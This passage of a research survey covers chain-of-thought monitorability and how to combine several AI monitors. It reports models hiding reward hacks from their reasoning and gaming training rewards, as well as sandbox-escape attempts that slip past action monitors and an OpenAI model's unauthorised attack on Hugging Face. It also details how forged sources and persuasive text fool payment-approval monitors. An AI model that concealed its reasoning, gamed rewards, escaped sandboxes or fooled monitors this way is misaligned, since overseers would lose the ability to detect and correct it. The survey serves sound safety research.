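| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After one round | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| After two rounds | 90% | 1% | 9% |

The table assumes that each round reproduces behaviour in proportion to how often it was rewarded, and that honest attempts keep succeeding a third of the time. Real training changes a model more gradually. Cheating falls from 10% to 6% after the first round, so the penalty seems to work, but after the second round it is back at almost 10%, and nearly all of it is silent. Selection can produce this result even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, as long as some rewarded attempts leave the cheating out of the reasoning.

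Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar case, in which a training run put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms associated with reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, became 61% less frequent during training. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

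If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while hacking became more common. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly level, which makes it more likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

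In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues reported that their monitors reliably caught reward hacks on coding tasks, but warned that training models against a monitor could make the models' reasoning less revealing. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite several later studies with similar findings.

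Grading a model's reasoning during training doesn't always do obvious damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI discovered it had accidentally graded reasoning in some of its training runs, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. The damage presumably depends on how often the grader saw the reasoning, how strongly it penalised what it saw, and how easily the model could earn the same reward without writing the penalised reasoning.

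### Measuring monitorability

Several studies from 2026 use a definition that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of what a model does. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, divide the tests into three types:

- **Influence:** whether the monitor can tell why a model gave an answer, for example because someone had put a hint in the prompt.
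- **Process:** whether it can tell which steps the model took. One test uses physics questions for which annotators have listed the theorems that lead to the solution.
- **Outcome:** whether it can predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

A common score, g-mean², multiplies recall by the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly passes:

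g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate).

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing. A monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate scores 0.86. One with 60% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate scores only 0.60, although a company with millions of harmless runs a day might well prefer it. The score works better for comparing models than for choosing a threshold.

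Tests of influence need a correction, because a model may choose the hinted answer without using the hint. If it gives that answer with probability p₁ when the hint is present and p₀ when it is absent, then at least a share

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the hinted answers depended on the hint. Suppose the model gives the answer 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, so that R is 75%. If the monitor finds the hint's influence in 60% of the hinted answers, the corrected recall is 60/75, or 80%. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) counts only hints and other interventions that change the output at least 5% of the time.

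Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the reasoning itself rather than a particular monitor's success. A language model scored each piece of reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is how easily the user could follow it, and on coverage, which is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer it contains. They tested five models on difficult questions and scored only responses with correct answers, because they wanted to know whether successful reasoning was visible.

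| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

By this measure, reasoning in a language other than the user's gets a legibility score of 0, even if a monitor could read it well. The researchers chose a human reader to give a cautious estimate and an early warning. The same reasoning can still get full marks for coverage, but high coverage means only that the reasoning contains enough to reach the answer. Something the model didn't mention may also have influenced it. The researchers did not test models that were trying to evade a monitor, and they recommend separate tests for that.

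Those five models are also old by now. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures monitorability indirectly, through how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Both tend to rise as models become more capable, so OpenAI expects monitoring through reasoning to become harder. The second measure is a rough guide at best. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the kind of control and the kind of test.

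Tests by Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also indicate a decline, part of it faster than they had expected. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reports some of their figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

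The companies report similar changes. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its predecessors. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than past models, but that its reasoning was still legible and informative.

### When the answer depends on written reasoning

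One reason for optimism has been that a model can't hide reasoning it needs to write down. According to this argument, if a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning, the written reasoning must be part of the real computation. If the model could have answered without it, the reasoning may be only a justification added afterwards.

Bürger and colleagues found that this distinction is too coarse, because a model may need to write down part of a problem without needing to write down the part that the monitor is looking for. They separate four levels, which they illustrate with a model that diagnoses a patient from symptoms, laboratory results and personal details such as age:

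0. The model may be able to make the diagnosis without writing anything.
1. It has to write something to reach the diagnosis, perhaps to convert the laboratory results into other units, but it can still take account of age separately.
2. It can't take account of age separately from the written reasoning. Age might subtly bias many of the steps, for example.
3. It has to spend a number of consecutive steps mainly on age.

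The researchers tested four language models at the first three levels. To make sure written reasoning was necessary, they used cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without it. They also required the personal detail to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than eight percentage points.

On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The researchers calculated these minimums with the same formula as for hints. For example, if a model is right 50% of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it isn't, at least a fifth of its correct answers depend on that information.

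Using a patient's sex in a diagnosis is often good medicine, so these omissions aren't misbehaviour. But they show that a factor can decide a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, even when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. A bias or a bad motive might also go unmentioned if it takes as little computation. The researchers expect monitoring to work better at the highest level, where the model has to spend many steps on what the monitor is meant to detect. That level probably includes a long plan to sabotage a project, but not a slight preference for one supplier over another.

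### Rewards for the wrong behaviour

Training can make a model's reasoning less revealing even if nobody penalises the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt trained three language models with rewards for something other than what the prompt asked for. The monitor, another language model, received the prompt, the purpose of the task and the reasoning, but not the answer. The figures below are averages over the three models. The score is a version of g-mean² that corrects for hacks the models would have produced anyway.

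| Task in the prompt | What the reward favoured | Hacking after training | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.21 |
| Score two answers that people liked equally | Preferring Gemini's answer to Claude's | 98% | 0.02 |
| Write a program that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 62% | 0.16 |

The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In the first task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. The reward depended only on the answer, so training did not reward models for making their reasoning match it.

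Counting the words would have caught every hack in the first task. But developers who reward the wrong behaviour usually don't know what they have rewarded, so they don't know what to count. Monitoring the reasoning is supposed to help in this situation.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what the reward seems to favour. They gave a language model examples from training with high and low rewards, asked it to describe the pattern, and added the best description to the prompts for further training. The models' real aim, such as the need to produce a faulty program, then began to appear in their output. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. This makes hacking easier to see, but somebody still has to correct the reward. The method also depends on the language model recognising the pattern, which may be harder in a large commercial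 training run than in these three tasks.

### Training a model to be easier to read

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for being informative about the output that follows it. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt. For reasoning z, output o and prompt x, the reward is

(1/L) × [log P(o | x, z) − log(average of P(o | x, zₖ))],

where L is the length of the output and the average covers the reasoning zₖ from all the attempts.

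Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of three other attempts. The average of the four probabilities is 0.35, and the part in square brackets is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. Bland remarks about following the instructions could precede any output, so if all four attempts contained only such remarks, the output would be equally likely after each and the reward would be zero.

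The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to evade during training. But the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code that predicts its outputs and that no one else can understand. The researchers discourage this by penalizing the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning.

They tested the method on a model they first trained to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor. The monitor's recall rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty, recall reached 54.5%, but the false positive rate reached 20.1%. Rewarding the model only for writing more raised recall to just 3.9%, so length alone explains little of the gain.

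The improved monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating. The method also takes more computing time, because informative reasoning tends to be longer. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to shorten its reasoning, which lowered its combined score for legibility and coverage from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of difficult science questions. Their method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the saving in length. They acknowledge that no training objective can rule out a model also getting better at selectively concealing its reasoning.

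### What the other remedies cost

The simplest way to stop a monitor from influencing training is to keep its verdicts out of the reward. Long's *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's version of this rule, which is to train only on a model's output and never on the method that produced it or the technique for inspecting that method. Developers who follow it give up a quick way to suppress visible misbehaviour and have to correct the tests or the reward instead, which may take much longer.

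The rule is also easy to break by accident. Redwood Research reports that the reasoning of three Anthropic models was exposed in 8% of their reinforcement learning episodes. OpenAI found its own mistakes with a system it built to scan training runs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that an undetected mistake could affect later models, because developers may use one model's reasoning to start training the next. The rule also does not address badly specified rewards, which reduced monitorability in Yan and Hewitt's experiments without any pressure from a monitor.

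A monitor that reads an agent's actions as well as its reasoning can catch steps the reasoning omits, such as deleting a file. Actions alone can be ambiguous, however. In one of the AI Security Institute's tests, researchers had models try to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do, while a monitor read only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure is for a pre-release version without its safeguards, in the least protected sandbox, and excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions.

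A model's reasoning can supply context that its actions lack. In 2026 an OpenAI model attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught this if it had been running, according to Davies and Bearman. But reading the reasoning as well as the actions takes more computing time, and a plausible explanation in the reasoning may lead the monitor to accept an action it would otherwise have flagged. Developers can check for this by also scoring the actions without the reasoning.

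The safest policy for reasoning that a monitor can't read is to send it for review instead of passing it. If a company runs a million agent tasks a day and 0.5% contain an unreadable passage, that is 5,000 reviews daily. Translation or a stronger monitor might resolve most of them, leaving a few hundred for people. The policy works best while unreadable reasoning is rare, as it was in the tests by Emmons and colleagues, where no piece of reasoning scored below 2 out of 4 for legibility. The review must not affect the reward, or training will favour readable reasoning whether or not it is honest. The policy also doesn't catch readable reasoning that leaves out the important part.

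Finally, developers can have a second model reword each stretch of reasoning before the first model continues from it. The rewording would probably destroy any message hidden in the original wording, while the stated meaning would survive. Rewording can't restore anything the model never wrote. It also roughly doubles the amount of text to generate, and any mistake in the rewording can spoil the answer. Li and colleagues warn that processed reasoning may lose the original's hesitations and self-corrections and seem more coherent, so the monitor should read the original as well.

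## Combining several monitors

A company that wants to check both an agent's reasoning and its actions can give them to one monitor or run a separate monitor on each. With separate monitors, it also needs a rule for turning several verdicts into one. There are three basic rules:

- **Any:** flag the input if at least one monitor flags it.
- **All:** flag the input only if every monitor flags it.
- **Average:** average the monitors' scores and flag the input if the result exceeds a threshold.

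### What each rule does to the errors

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful inputs and falsely flag 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Under the "any" rule, a harmful input passes only if both monitors miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The false positive rate rises to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. Under the "all" rule, a single miss lets the input through, so the system misses 1 − 0.9² = 19% of harmful inputs, but it falsely flags only 0.01% of harmless ones.

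If the two monitors always make the same errors, both rules miss 10% and falsely flag 1%, just as either monitor would alone, so the second monitor adds expense without improving accuracy.

Most pairs fall between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the standard formula for the chance that both monitors miss the same harmful input:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

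where p₁ and p₂ are the monitors' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The same formula works for false alarms. The table applies it to the example, using the same correlation for both kinds of error.

| Correlation between errors | "Any": harm missed | "Any": falsely flagged | "All": harm missed | "All": falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 1.99% | 19% | 0.01% |
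| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 (fully shared) | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

The choice of rule also determines the direction of tolerance. The "any" rule flags whatever either monitor flags, so it widens the flagged region. An attacker who wants to get harm through has to find an input that both monitors pass, while one who wants to force an alarm has to fool only one monitor. The "all" rule widens the passed region and reverses these requirements.

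The "any" rule also raises more false alarms, so a fairer comparison is with a single monitor at the same false positive rate. To keep the pair's false positive rate at 1%, the developers would have to tighten each monitor to about 0.5%. If each monitor then missed 14% of harmful inputs instead of 10%, the pair would miss only about 2%, provided the errors were independent.

Averaging uses information that the other rules discard. Suppose the detective forum has two spoiler filters with thresholds of 0.8, and both give a post a score of 0.75. The "any" and "all" rules both let it through. But if the filters make different mistakes, few harmless posts will get a high score from both, so the moderators can set the threshold for the average at 0.7, say, without adding false alarms. The averaging rule then flags the post.

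*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that flagging when any monitor fires helps when monitors miss different things, and flagging only when all of them fire helps when they raise different false alarms. Its test paired a monitor based on a model's internal features with a hand-written rule for a simple grammatical task. Requiring both to flag removed every false alarm without missing anything, but the hand-written rule raised no false alarms on its own, so the test is weak evidence for combining them.

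### Why monitors make the same mistakes

Similar training is one cause of shared errors. The five classifiers that Feng and colleagues trained on the same conversations missed the same failures, so using all five did not help. Different models can also fail together. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on medical questions and found that many of the groups' high-risk errors were unanimous. On average, a group performed more like its typical member and did not outperform its best one.

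Some inputs are also hard for every monitor, which makes shared weaknesses difficult to measure. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open language model from 2023, and ran an automated attack against each one separately. For any two safeguards other than the strongest, the correlation between the harmful requests that succeeded was between 0.49 and 0.65. The model was more likely to answer some harmful requests than others, which could produce correlations this high even if the safeguards shared no blind spots. When the researchers ran the same attack several times against the model with no safeguards, the results of separate runs had an average correlation of 0.62.

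Even a real overlap in these results would leave open whether an attacker could get a request past both monitors at once. That requires a single wording that works on both, and the request may need a different wording for each monitor.

### A probe and a text classifier

Monitors that use different evidence may make more independent errors. Cunningham and colleagues tested this at Anthropic with a probe and two text classifiers, one about three times the size of the other. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers had not been trained on any exchanges from these red-teamers.

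The researchers averaged the scores of different pairs of monitors in log-odds and set every system to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats. The probe and the larger classifier together let through the fewest successful attacks, and did substantially better than either alone. The two text classifiers did only modestly better together than separately, even though that pair costs more to run.

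The researchers also compared how the monitors ranked the same attacks from least to most suspicious. The larger classifier's ranking agreed more with the smaller classifier's than with the probe's. All three monitors had similar training data, so the difference probably came from their inputs. Comparing the pairs on the same exchanges also reduces the problem that Alotaibi and Ahmed identified, because each pair was tested on the same mix of easy and hard cases.

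The exact results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each pair's weights using the same attacks they tested it on. This probably matters little for the probe and the larger classifier, which did almost as well with equal weights. A bigger limitation is that the red-teamers hadn't aimed these attacks at the combination, and the rankings don't show how hard it is to find inputs that mislead both monitors.

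Two other groups found a similar benefit. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, combined a probe with a small, less accurate text monitor, and the pair still did better than either alone. Kramár and colleagues also got fewer errors by combining a probe with a language model, but sending the language model too many cases raised the error rate again, evidently because it was worse than the probe on some cases where the probe was confident. Their margins of error were wide, and they chose the best settings using results on the test data.

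### Testing the whole system

Developers may test each monitor separately and calculate how well the monitors will work together. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared such calculations with direct tests of a complete system, which refused a request if any one of its safeguards flagged it.

Most of the seven did little against an attack designed to evade them. One probe blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of those that used the attack, and it flagged 26% of harmless requests on similar subjects. Under the "any" rule, such a monitor adds many false alarms and almost no protection from a capable attacker. Anthropic's result is consistent with this, because its probe was better trained and the attacks in its test did not adapt to the probe.

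The strongest safeguard, a guard model, reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. But a different automated attack succeeded against it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts. A developer who tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated how much the guard helped.

The researchers then removed the guard model and attacked the other six safeguards together. They had calculated from the separate tests that 47% of the harmful requests would succeed, but 57% did. They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. Chance probably explains part of it, because an automated attack doesn't find every weakness each time it runs. The calculation counted a request only if six separate attacks had all succeeded, whereas an attack on the complete system had to succeed only once. The six safeguards together were still better than the best one alone, which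 let through 65%, but none of the four pairs the researchers tested did better than the stronger safeguard in it.

The complete system also refused more harmless requests than expected from the separate tests. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of a set of harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, but the complete system refused 83%. Two of the safeguards changed how the model answered instead of just flagging inputs, and together they caused refusals that neither had caused separately. Monitors that only read and flag should interact less, so the 83% figure may not apply to them. The complete system refused all but two of another 400 harmless requests, which were chosen because models often refuse them by mistake.

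### Twelve monitors and three sources

The "any" and "all" rules treat every monitor's verdict alike, but two monitors that read the same forged document are likely to make the same mistake. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested a rule that accounts for what each monitor reads.

In the experiment, an AI agent proposes to pay a supplier, and monitors decide whether the payment should go ahead. Three sources contain the correct account and amount: the invoice email, the supplier's record in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's online portal. Zanolini paired each of four small language models, from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google, with each source, giving 12 monitors. Every monitor also read the user's request, the proposed payment and the agent's note justifying it.

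Here, a missed detection is a fraudulent payment that goes through, and a forced alarm is a correct payment that an attacker gets blocked. Zanolini's pilot study assumed that the same groups of monitors would be vulnerable to both. On that assumption, the results implied that no rule could always stop fraud and always let correct payments through. Zanolini then noticed in the results that the two kinds of attack fooled different groups. He fixed new predictions and criteria in advance (pre-registration) and tested them on new payments and new attacks.

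False information in one source could cause the four monitors that read that source to approve a fraud, but it almost never affected the other eight. In 99.9% of 3,120 attempted frauds, all the monitors that wrongly approved had read the same source. Text in the agent's justification hardly ever led a monitor to approve a fraud.

Blocking attacks, by contrast, worked through the justification, which all 12 monitors read. The most effective texts placed there made eight to ten of the monitors reject correct payments, regardless of which source they had read. When Zanolini hid the justification from the monitors, every blocking text lost nearly all of its effect.

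Using models from different companies gave little protection by itself. Across all the attacks, sharing a source was a good predictor of whether two monitors would be fooled together, while using the same model had almost no predictive value.

### Counting sources instead of votes

These results suggest approving a payment only if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources. If an attacker then falsifies one source and all four monitors that read it approve the fraudulent payment, those four approvals are not enough for it to go through. A blocking text may cause nine of the 12 monitors to reject a correct payment, but the payment still goes through if the remaining three have read different sources.

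Zanolini compared this rule with several ways of counting votes, using attacks that were not used to choose the rules' settings. The weighted vote gives more weight to monitors that were more accurate in training.

| Condition for approving a payment | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 monitors approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| At least seven approve | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| At least five approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
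| Weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Approvals from two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Nearly all the correct payments in this test came with an attack meant to block them, so the last column mostly measures forced alarms. The first three rows directly support the earlier prediction that wide flagging makes alarms easier to force. Requiring all 12 approvals is the same as the "any" rule, since one objection stops the payment. With the same monitors and attacks in every row, requiring more approvals blocked many more correct payments and prevented hardly any additional fraud.

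At the same level of safety, the two-source rule did better than the weighted vote by 6.5 percentage points, which met the pre-registered criterion of at least five. The advantage was less certain against unfamiliar attacks. When Zanolini held out all the attacks aimed at one company's model, the difference shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points, depending on the company.

Averages can hide one very effective attack, so Zanolini also let an attacker choose the best of 84 attacks against each rule. The chosen attack blocked 10% of correct payments under the two-source rule, 60% under the weighted vote and all of them under a simple majority. The attacker never got a fraud approved under any of the three rules.

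### The attack that no rule could handle

Zanolini had also predicted that some rule over the 12 monitors would work against every attack in the study. This prediction failed. The reason is easiest to see with three monitors: one language model reads the invoice, another reads the portal, and a simple program checks the accounting record. Consider two attacks on different days:

1. A persuasive text makes both language models reject a correct payment, so only the program approves.
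2. Someone forges the accounting record to support a fraud, so only the program approves.

The verdicts are the same for both payments, but only the first should go through, so no rule that uses only the verdicts can decide both correctly.

In general, let A be a group of monitors that one attack can fool into approving a fraud, and R a group that another attack can fool into blocking a correct payment. A rule that handles every such attack exists only if

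A ∪ R ≠ M for every A and R,

where M is the set of all the monitors. For each pair of attacks, at least one monitor must resist both.

In the main study, one text fooled 10 of the 12 monitors into blocking correct payments. The other two had read the invoice, and a forged invoice could make both of them approve a fraud. Zanolini therefore reported a negative result for the worst case, under criteria fixed in advance. The practical damage was smaller than this may suggest, because the analysis counts a monitor as fooled if it errs at least half the time. Some of the 10 still approved some correct payments, so the two-source rule could still let through at least 90% of them, even against the attack chosen to defeat it.

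A pre-registered second test added a rule engine, a simple program that compares the payment's details with the accounting record. It ignores the justification, so it kept approving correct payments under the attack that had fooled ten other monitors. Correct payments then had approvals from two sources, and the condition held for every attack in the study. With this thirteenth monitor, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote count.

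A forged accounting record can still make the rule engine give a wrong verdict. If an attacker forged that record and also caused every language model to reject, no monitor would approve a correct payment. Zanolini calculates that withstanding this attack would take three monitors that persuasive text can't influence, each with an independent record. How the verdicts are combined also matters, because in a simple majority vote the 12 language models could outvote the rule engine.

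### Stronger models

Zanolini separately tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2 on a sample of the pilot's payments. These tests were not pre-registered, and the attacks had been developed against the small models. Forged details in a source still fooled every model that read them, because nothing in that source revealed the forgery. Better models therefore do not remove the need for independent sources.

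They resisted persuasion much better, with one exception. The attacks' text never fooled Opus or Astra in either direction, and it made Argon block only one correct payment. But DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 45% of the correct payments that came with a persuasive justification. All three of its copies read the same justification, so no way of combining them solved the problem. With the other models, requiring any two of three approvals worked as well as counting sources, because each copy read a different source and hardly any could be persuaded to block. Counting sources therefore works better than counting votes mainly when only some of the monitors can be persuaded.

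Zanolini also had two language models write attacks specifically for Opus. One set fooled it in none of 640 verdicts, and the other in 11 of 640. All 11 involved the same text, which was the attacking model's refusal to write an attack. Opus took this odd message in the invoice as a sign of tampering. In a follow-up test, it rejected 30% of correct payments whose invoices contained the message, while the other three models rejected none.

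This caution is reasonable for one monitor, but if every monitor had to approve, an attacker could exploit it to block correct payments. Suppose two monitors read sources that look tampered with and each independently rejects 30% of correct payments, while a rule engine approves all of them. Requiring all three approvals would let through 0.7² = 49% of correct payments, while requiring any two would let through 1 − 0.3² = 91%.

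### How far payments resemble other monitoring

The study's results apply best to other actions that a company can check against independent records, such as refunds, changes of address and requests for access. The exact percentages may differ even for these actions, because they come from one invented payment task. Two systems that copy their data from the same database should count as one source.

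Misuse monitoring differs from Zanolini's setting in three ways. Zanolini assumes that the person asking for the payment is honest, while in misuse monitoring the user may be the attacker. The user also writes much of what the monitor reads, so a conversation is more like the agent's justification than an accounting record. And no record can settle whether a chemistry question is dangerous, because that depends on judgment.

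The two-source rule could even be harmful there. It works for payments because each source can expose a fraud on its own, so two approvals from different sources are strong evidence that a payment is correct. In a conversation, only one monitor may have access to the decisive evidence. Suppose the detective forum has separate filters for the question, the reply and the member's earlier posts, and only the reply contains the spoiler. If two approvals were enough, the filters for the question and the earlier posts would let the spoiler through even if the reply filter caught it. For rare and very serious harm, the "any" rule or an average that gives a confident monitor enough weight is probably safer, despite the additional false alarms.

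A probe and a text classifier both depend on the same conversation, so they are not independent sources in Zanolini's sense either, and one disguise might fool both. Their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, which is a good reason to combine them, but an attacker doesn't have to forge two separate records to defeat the pair.

Monitors of AI agents fall in between. An agent writes its own reasoning, but the computer it runs on can keep a separate log of its actions, and an independent test can check the result. Zanolini suggests studying the approval of code changes next, with tests and a written specification as the sources. The main uncertainty is whether persuasive text would be as ineffective at getting harmful actions approved as it was with payments. In work from Redwood Research that Zanolini cites, such text did make monitors of coding agents pass harmful actions.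 If one text can persuade monitors that use different sources, the number of sources no longer guarantees safety.
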